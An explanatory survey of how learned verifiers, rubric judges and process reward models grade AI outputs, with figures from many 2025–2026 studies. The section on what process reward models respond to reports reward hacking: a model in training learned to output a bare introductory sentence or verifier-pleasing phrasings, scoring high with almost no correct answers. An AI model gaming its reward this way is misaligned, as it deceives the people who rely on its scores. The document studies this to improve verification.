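For requirement 6, that the recommendation follows from the findings, the hospital would want to know which step of the reasoning fails. A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far, and judges the latest step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the usual training data, in which each solution is labeled with the position of its first wrong step or marked as having none. Later steps get no label, because it is unclear whether a step that follows properly from a wrong one should count as correct.

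These labels are expensive. PRM800K, the most widely used set, has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one way to avoid human labels, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step. The step's label is the share of attempts that reach the reference answer, so if six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. But this measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. A strong model may correct an earlier mistake and still reach the answer, while a weak model may fail after a sound step.

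Rahman and colleagues instead had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. To test the result, they labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. Their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of steps and a single check on 76%. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes most of the time.

Formal verification tools can also supply step labels. A verifier trained on these labels still only predicts whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes such prediction from running a program that tests the step directly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its verifier judges every step and then the whole solution, but is rewarded only for the final judgement. The verifier is meant to learn to judge steps accurately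 because doing so helps it predict the outcome. This should work better when the outcome depends on the steps being valid than when wrong steps often lead to right answers.

The number of labels a verifier needs depends heavily on the model it starts from. Khalifa and colleagues trained a discriminative process reward model on 712,000 step labels. To train a generative one, they had a reasoning model write critiques, kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels, and trained the same base model on those. The generative verifier used only about 8,000 step labels but scored up to 8 F1 points higher. A thousand critiques can't teach a model much mathematics. The model could probably already follow the solutions, and training probably taught it to check them instead of solving the problem again, and to finish with a verdict. After training, the share of unusable verdicts fell for every base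 model but one.

Writing out reasons does not always help a verifier, though. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that gave only a verdict on each step reached an F1 score of 67.5, compared with 65.7 for one that explained its reasoning before each verdict.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), developers first trained generative verifiers to imitate good critiques and more recently have used reinforcement learning. A well-documented example of the newer approach is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Its verifier judges whether a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is valid, a property that is both semantic and objective.

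Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 competition problems that call for a proof. A model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them on three levels:

- **1:** the proof is complete and rigorous, with every step justified.
- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

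The verifier reads the problem, the proof and these scoring rules. It writes an analysis that lists any faults, and ends with a score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the reward in the first version of the training was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reply contains a set phrase introducing the evaluation and another set phrase followed by a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. This symbolic check would pass nonsense in the right format. All the mathematical judgement in the reward comes from the experts' scores.

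This reward is seriously flawed because it doesn't depend on whether the faults the verifier reports exist. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case. If the verifier gives it 0.5 but objects to a true inequality, it still earns the full reward of 1.

Shao and colleagues fixed this with meta-verification. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict their grades. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are spurious and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the faults are real but the score doesn't match them. The new reward multiplies in this grade:

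$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

For example, suppose that the experts scored a proof 0, and the verifier gives it 0.5 and reports one real fault and one invented one, in the correct format. Then $R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |0.5 - 0| = 0.5$ and $R_{\text{meta}} = 0.5$, so the reward is $1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Here are some other cases, all with the correct format:

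| Experts' score | Verifier's score | Faults it reports | Old reward | Meta-score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | One real, one invented | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | All invented | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | All real | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have a meta-score of 1 because, under the meta-verifier's instructions, an analysis that reports no faults counts as reasonable even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore penalises a verifier for inventing faults, but only the comparison with the experts' score penalises it for missing them.

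The third factor raised the average quality grade of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for raising them, so human experts might have found a smaller improvement.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a newer proof verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. Their meta-verifier compares each analysis with an expert's own analysis of the same proof, so it can penalise missed faults too. They also found that right verdicts often rest on wrong reasons. Across the eleven model configurations they tested, the average share of invalid proofs that a model caught fell by 12.3 percentage points when its reasons had to be right as well. (Ball's CAPE trains its learned verifiers by a similar recipe.)

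Experts can't score proofs as fast as models write them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports faults $m$ times. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the assessments confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or out of the dataset.

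In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

The procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and because repeated attempts find more faults. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular gap, the chance that 16 independent analyses all miss it is $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. Repetition doesn't help with an error that the verifier never detects. The procedure labels a proof with that kind of error 1, which trains the next verifier to accept similar proofs.

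The contest results are good evidence that the verifier's approval indicated a correct proof, because mathematicians did the final grading. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every proof that solved its problem completely had passed all 64 analyses.

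### Writing rubrics outside mathematics

A mathematician can score a proof with three levels and a few lines of instructions. Medical advice or a change to a large program must meet more requirements to be correct, so developers usually break them into a list of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, call a rubric analytic if it scores each criterion separately and holistic if it gives one overall score. Their software makes a separate model call for each criterion, because a judge that scores them together may be too generous about an answer's facts if it finds the answer well written. The judge can also return "cannot assess" when the answer doesn't contain enough information, and the user decides in advance whether that counts as a failure.

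Many rubrics are themselves the work of language models. For *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with reference answers, and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria for each. The model marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. One version of the score is a weighted share of the criteria that a response meets:

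$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge says that the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a total deficit of $40 \times 65 \times 0.3 = 780$ units but an initial dose of only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the dose of about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. Suppose a response applies the formula, uses the patient's data and notes how severe the acidosis is, but then recommends all 780 units with no warning. It meets criteria worth 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and scores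 $2.0/5.3$, or 38%. A weighted sum therefore gives partial credit for advice that could harm the patient, unless someone adds a rule that failing an essential criterion fails the whole response.

In the other version of the score, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, though it is harder to see how the judge weighed each criterion. Models trained with unweighted rubrics scored slightly higher on a medical benchmark (38.8%) than models trained with weighted ones (37.2%).

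In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), small models write responses of varying quality to an instruction, and a larger model uses these to write a grading checklist of yes-or-no questions about how a response could fail. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, these checklists covered more of what matters than checklists written from the instruction alone (82% against 74%), and their items were more often about a single point (90% against 68%).

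To grade an item, the judge gives 25 scores from 0 to 100, and the method averages them. For items that code can decide exactly, such as whether a keyword appears, a program also returns 0 or 100, and the method averages that with the judge's score. This is a strange choice, because the program has already settled the question. If the keyword is missing but the judge gives 90, the item still scores 45.

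A criterion can also be so vague that grading it requires knowledge the judge lacks. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore a code repository before writing criteria for a bug fix. The criteria covered the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as weakening a test, and likely behaviour when the code runs. A second model then graded each patch against these criteria without running any code. Their summary of the work, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), compares two criteria for the same problem. The criterion written with access to the repository names the file to change and the interface to preserve. The other requires only that the patch "touch the right code path and fix the filtering behavior", so the judge has to work out which path is right.

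The method picked one patch out of 16 for each task in SWE-bench Verified. With patches from one model, the chosen patch passed the official tests on 40.6% of tasks. The rate was 37.1% for a judge with no rubric, 33.6% for tests written by an agent, and 22.6% for random choice. Without access to the repository, the rubrics did 4 points worse, so they had no advantage over a judge with no rubric. With patches from a second model, removing access lowered the result by only 1.4 points, and most of the advantage remained.

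Rubrics can also be too specific. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the rubric criteria failed by patches that passed the official tests but scored low on the rubric. It rated 54% of these criteria as useful, for instance because the patch had missed the root cause. The other 46% were redundant, contradicted the task or required one particular fix, as some of SWE-bench Verified's own tests do.

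Even a well-written criterion may not tell the judge where to look. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) analysed 2,464 criteria for grading agents' financial work. One common kind requires the judge to recalculate a figure from its inputs and compare it with the one in the finished document. Two criteria of this kind may require different files, so the judge needs tools and must decide which ones to open as it works. A judge that sees only a text version of a spreadsheet may not see the formula that contains the error.

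### What a reference answer adds

A verifier given a trusted reference answer can check whether the output matches it, which is usually easier than judging whether the output is right without one. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses generative verifiers this way in fields where answers vary too much in form for code to compare them.

Gunjal and colleagues' experiments allow a rough estimate of how much a reference helps. They trained the same small model with four kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that doctors wrote:

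| | Reward without a rubric | Reward with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| With a reference answer | 31.7% | 35.9% |

A reference and a rubric each added about 8 points alone and 12 together. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as rubrics written by people (34.8%). But HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it may favour models trained on them.

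A reference answer can also mislead a verifier. When Rahman and colleagues gave a verifier the correct final answer, it tended to accept flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer and to reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. A process reward model trained on these step labels performed slightly worse than one trained on labels from majority voting without a reference (an F1 score of 66.4 against 67.5).

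Zhang and colleagues used reference solutions only to prepare training data. If a model writes critiques without a reference and the developers keep those with the right verdict, many bad critiques survive, because a yes-or-no guess is right half the time. The model finds the real error more easily when it can compare the answer with a correct solution. The finished verifier works without a reference, so it can grade problems that nobody has solved.

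### What the training aims at

In all these methods, training rewards agreement with labels on a sample. If DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier always uses the right format, for instance, maximising its original reward is the same as minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s'_i - s_i|,$$

the average distance between its scores and the experts' scores on the $n$ proofs in the training set. The hospital would care about something else, which is whether the verifier is right about the next answer, which no expert has scored.

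The hospital can estimate how often the verifier will be wrong by testing it on answers not used in training. Suppose doctors label 400 such answers, chosen at random, and the verifier disagrees with them on 20. Its error rate is then about 5%, give or take 2 percentage points, if future answers resemble the sample. This average doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. It also measures agreement with the doctors, so a verdict that repeats their mistake counts as correct.

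The estimate no longer applies if the answers change, as they would if the hospital added a new class of drugs or replaced the assistant with a better model. *VeriGate* (2026) names both imperfect labels and this kind of mismatch as weaknesses of process reward models. Even selecting among answers can cause a mismatch. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Montgomery and colleagues used their discriminative verifier to pick the highest-scoring of 32 solutions. The pick was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the most common answer. Wrong solutions that the verifier badly overrates may be rare, but picking the highest of 32 scores makes it more likely that one is selected.

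The choice of training proofs can also bias a verifier's verdicts. Kong and colleagues asked experts to label proofs that were hard to judge, and most of these contained errors. A verifier trained only on them would have learned to reject proofs too often. The team therefore had models repair some of the flawed proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions as examples of valid proofs. Other models approved the repairs, so those labels are less certain than the experts' labels.

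Verifiers often work beyond the data they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues' verifier, trained on grade-school problems, caught an algebra slip in a competition problem, though its score of 0.438 was only narrowly a rejection. Khalifa and colleagues' verifier was trained only on mathematics and still beat a discriminative verifier on science questions and code. But these results cover particular models on particular tests, so to find out how well a verifier judges any other kind of output, someone has to label new examples and count its errors.

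## How accurate are learned verifiers on logical validity and other semantic properties?

Mathematical proofs are a good test of whether models can judge logical validity, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof works. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested eleven model configurations on 888 proofs that language models had written for problems from university exams, a student contest and textbooks. Experts read each proof to the end and separated errors that break the argument from slips that a small correction would fix. Many other benchmarks label only the first error, which may be one of those slips.

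Each model saw the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It had to decide whether the proof was valid and explain why. Another model then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, a task on which it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. Here are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
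|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

No model located the faults in much more than half of the invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of them, but only 55.1% for the right reasons, so about a quarter of its correct rejections were for the wrong reasons. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer, but its reasons for rejecting them matched the experts' more than 90% of the time, so a rejection from Claude was good evidence of a real fault. Its approval was weak evidence that a proof was valid, because if half of a set of such proofs were valid, only 61% of those it accepted would be, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5.

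These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept only proofs on which a smaller verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed. This removed proofs that were obviously right or wrong.

GPT-5.5 tended to reject proofs over minor details and overlook errors in reasoning. Of the 95 valid proofs it rejected in the error analysis, it had graded 94 too harshly, often for omitting a conventional step or for a harmless choice of notation. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs, two-thirds of which contained reasoning errors such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument.

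Models that are better at writing proofs are also better at rejecting invalid ones, but they aren't much better judges overall. On 31 doctoral-level problems, the models' rank as provers correlated strongly with the share of invalid proofs they rejected for the right reasons (0.78) but only weakly with a measure that also includes their verdicts on valid proofs (0.21). The strongest prover, GPT-5.5, rejected almost half of the valid proofs.

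Training on expert labels seems to help with both kinds of error. Kong and colleagues tested their 35-billion-parameter verifier on 94 proofs it had not trained on. It accepted 15% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 20% and rejected 37%. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, their verifier checks each proof several times, and in this test a proof had to pass all eight checks. That rule cut false acceptances from 23% to 15% and raised false rejections by only two percentage points. With so few proofs, changing a handful of verdicts would noticeably change any of these figures.

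### Proof grading with a reference solution

A reference solution makes grading easier, but models given one still grade less accurately than experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Experts graded the resulting 48 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7.

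The study compared graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Disagreements are weighted by the square of their size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. Two experts had a kappa of 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other for 85% of the solutions. Every model scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model scored 0.53 when given neither.

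Most of the models examined in detail gave grades that were too high even when they had the marking scheme. Gemini 3 Pro's grades averaged about 1.4 points too high and Kimi K2.5's about 2.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's averaged 0.6 too low. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they often couldn't follow the reference solution.

Ospanov and colleagues improved some of these results by having a model argue for each of the eight possible grades and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63. The sample is small, though, and a textbook solution with an inserted error may be easier or harder to grade than a proof a model wrote from scratch.

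*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three cheap open models on 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs, giving each model a reference proof and a rubric. When a proof was accepted only if all three models passed it, precision was 85.5%, so human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three models agreed with the human graders about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

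So verifiers from the first part of 2026 could catch many invalid proofs, but a single approval was not strong evidence that a proof was valid. Newer models are better at mathematics and may well make fewer of these mistakes, but they also write more convincing proofs, so the error rates above may not hold for them.

### What process reward models respond to

A benchmark score doesn't show what a verifier is responding to. To find out, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, changed one thing at a time in the input to two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. Both are much smaller and older than the models in the proof tests.

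Some changes kept the mathematics intact, such as replacing "Compute the sum of the first three terms" with "Add the initial three numbers together". A good verifier's score should stay the same. Other changes should have made the score collapse. For example, a question might say that Jeff's work is 8 miles away while the solution still used the original 3 miles, or a solution might suddenly assume that two numbers are both greater than 20. The scores run from 0 to 1, and these are the average changes:

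| Change to the input | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers changed in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

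Both models' scores changed very little when answers were reworded, which is reassuring because older reward models often favoured longer answers. But Skywork barely lowered its score for inserted assumptions. Qwen penalised most of them heavily but missed a substantial minority.

The paper reports conflicting results for solutions paired with unrelated questions. In the text and charts, Skywork's score usually fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly changed, but the table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen. Either way, at least one of the models often gave a high score to a solution to a different problem.

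Tiwari and colleagues then tested whether a model in training would find such weaknesses on its own. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary combines the two runs, reporting rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

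The low accuracy alone proves little, because a model this small can solve very few AIME problems and might not have improved even with a perfect verifier. But a perfect verifier would have kept the reward low.

The two runs went wrong differently. Qwen scores each step for errors, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score as the reward. The model in training learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it, which contains no errors. (Some prompted judges also accept near-empty answers, as Gupta and Joshi report.)

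With Skywork, the model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To see how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but only 0.472 once the trained model's solutions had been reworded. So 43% of the gain disappeared with the wording:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

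This is a much larger effect than the average change of 0.02 from rewording ordinary solutions. The tests used different sizes of Skywork, but the most likely explanation is that the model being trained learned the particular phrasings to which the verifier was sensitive. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it can't have come from correct solutions because there were almost none. A verifier can therefore look more robust in a test on ordinary solutions than it will be when a model is trained against it.

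### Matching answers to a reference

Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is easier than judging a proof, and learned verifiers do better at it. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a reference answer and one model's response. Experts labelled whether each response matched its reference answer. A verifier has to match "NaCl" with "sodium chloride", for example, because they are the same substance.

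In the simplest setting, the verifier read only the final answer and had to reply in a word or two. The best verifier, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for this job, was right 89.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.5% in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. Each of the four subjects has about 1,000 questions, so its accuracy in mathematics must have been near 79%. Always answering "wrong" would have scored 55%.

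Models trained as verifiers tended not to recognize correct answers in unusual forms, while general models more often accepted wrong answers. The general models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the short replies put those that normally reason before answering at a disadvantage. These results are weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do.

Rule-based checkers are still more accurate than learned verifiers on some mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on competition problems in which a model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. They conclude that model verifiers tend to err towards accepting answers, but there are exceptions. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

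### Rubric items and open-ended work

Models also make mistakes on individual rubric criteria. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 judges could tell whether a response met a single criterion. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response met and its accuracy on criteria the response didn't meet, so a judge that always answers "met" scores 50%.

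The benchmark leaves out the easiest cases. Four models first judged each response against its whole list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easier set. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 judged the rest after reading the four models' reasons, and the criteria on which these two agreed became the harder set.

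Of the twelve judges tested on the harder set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, barely better than guessing, GPT-5.1 scored 72.28%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04%. o3 scored highest, at 84.81%, which is unsurprising because it had helped to set the labels. Two people checked 160 labels from across the benchmark and agreed with 85.0%, so some of the judges' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier. A newer benchmark, in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), has human labels for all 2,458 items, so no judge is graded against labels it helped to set.

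Judges found some criteria about form hard. On formatting and structure, four judges' accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 86.1%. GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time about whether things were in the required order. Code could check many of these cases.

With reasoning enabled, GPT-4.1 also did better when it judged one criterion at a time (82.2%) than when it judged the whole list at once (70.4%). The choice of judge can change a benchmark score substantially. When three judges graded the same model's responses, the scores ranged from 55% to 80% with whole lists and no reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with one criterion at a time and reasoning.

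By contrast, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, found that breaking a rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than giving the model one complete rubric. The study compared five ways of prompting a model to score open-ended answers, using five models and four sets of expert grades. The complete rubric worked best, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points.

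The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Pan and colleagues counted correct verdicts on individual criteria, while Dev and colleagues measured how close the final score came to an expert's. If experts don't simply add up criteria when they grade, a judge could be right about more criteria and still produce a worse total. Splitting therefore makes more sense for the hospital if it needs to know whether a particular requirement is met than if it wants one overall grade.

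In several cases, the single rubric matched or beat non-expert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good reason to replace non-expert graders with a model, but not to replace experts.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

A verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the solution it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without a reference answer. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct.

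Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of wrong solutions when they came from a stronger model, while acceptance of correct solutions rose only slightly.

This is probably because weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model that misses a case early on may reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found that visible mistakes became less frequent as the models got stronger. Faulty labels could also explain part of the effect, since a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors may be correct answers mislabeled because of a mistake in the answer key or the checker.

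Suppose the weak model is right 40% of the time, the strong model is right 80% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from either model. With the false-positive rates above, about 65% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be correct, 25 points more than without a verifier. For the strong model, 81% would be correct, a gain of one point.

Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4o filtered solutions to a set of fairly easy problems. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy lead over Gemma 2 9B fell from 10.3 points before filtering to 2.5 points afterwards.

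Verifiers reject more correct solutions when the problems are harder. They often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution when their own is wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers in these experiments rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Stronger verifiers usually do better, but on hard mathematics problems balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%.

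All of these models are old now, and none of the proof-grading studies above varied the strength of the model that wrote the proofs, so it is less certain that the same decline occurs when one 2026 frontier model grades another. However, the explanation for the decline doesn't depend on the models being weak.

### Judges share each other's mistakes

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to take a majority vote among several. If nine judges were each right about 68% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers.

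The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This is a small version of the hospital's requirement 5, that a source supports the sentence citing it. The correct label for each of 1,000 pairs was the one that a majority of 100 people chose.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%.

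The shortfall comes from shared mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, their votes are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Here the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Choosing judges from different developers did not help much either, as the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

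Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

The figure of two votes may be too low, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and some shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. The result may not apply to newer models or to checking long proofs, since most of the models date from 2024 or 2025 and judging a pair of sentences is a simpler task.

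A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it outperformed every one of its members. Errors were more correlated between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding a new model helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing one.

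### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The proof tests showed that models sometimes reject an invalid proof because of a fault it doesn't contain. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked for the same problem in everyday tasks, where judges choose the better of two responses. They split human experts' written reasons for each choice into separate points, asked each of 19 models for its five main reasons, and measured what share of the experts' points the model's reasons covered.

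The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, covered only about 40%. Two older OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's coverage was almost 50% lower.

A model with a low score may still have given good reasons that the experts didn't mention. In some cases, though, the reasons were clearly poor. One prompt asked for advertisements within a limit of 100, which the experts took to mean characters. The better response had the heading "Under 100 Characters" and kept to the limit, while the other exceeded it. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the better response, but o3 gave the lengths as a reason, while o3-mini credited the heading.

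When Wang and colleagues trained a judge with a reward only for choosing correctly, the quality of its reasons declined. They then multiplied that reward by a score for its reasons, and coverage of the experts' points rose from 25% to 37%. The resulting judge's accuracy on two other benchmarks also rose, by an average of five percentage points. DeepSeekMath-V2's training uses scores from its meta-verifier in much the same way.

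A judge that relies on the heading will be right as long as headings are accurate. If a model trained against that judge learned to add the heading to advertisements of any length, the judge would start accepting responses that break the limit. Its earlier accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

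## When can a semantic requirement be rewritten as a structural one?

Learned verifiers make enough mistakes that developers have good reason to avoid them where they can. One way is to replace a requirement that code can't check, such as that an answer is good medical advice, with one that it can, such as that every drug in the answer is on the hospital's list. If developers can restate most requirements like this, symbolic checks can do most of the grading.

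Ball makes the strongest case for this approach in the CAPE paper, arguing that many requirements seem subjective only because nobody has said who the output is for and which rules apply. People disagree about what good customer service is, but a company can require its assistant to acknowledge a customer's problem before offering a solution, and never to promise a date without checking availability. Ball estimates that 89% of the production failures in the paper's case studies broke requirements that were objective in this sense.

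### How CAPE turns requirements into rules

In CAPE, a language model first reads the output and extracts a structured record, which Ball calls a PredicateGraph. The record lists the output's entities (such as drugs), factual claims, citations, calculations, calls to software tools and blocks of code. A symbolic check then applies policies, which are rules about the record. Two policies for the hospital might be

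$$\text{for every } d \text{ in drugs: } d \in \text{hospital list}, \qquad \text{for every } c \text{ in claims: } \text{count}(\text{citations of } c) \ge 1.$$

Ball's policy language has arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", and list functions such as "all", "count" and "filter". It has no loops that could run forever, so every policy finishes, and a policy always gives the same verdict on the same record. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because a policy examines a finite record and doesn't have to predict what a program will do. When a check fails, the verdict includes the reason. For example, if a model calculated 7.095 but passed 7.1 to a tool, the message is "7.1 != 7.095".

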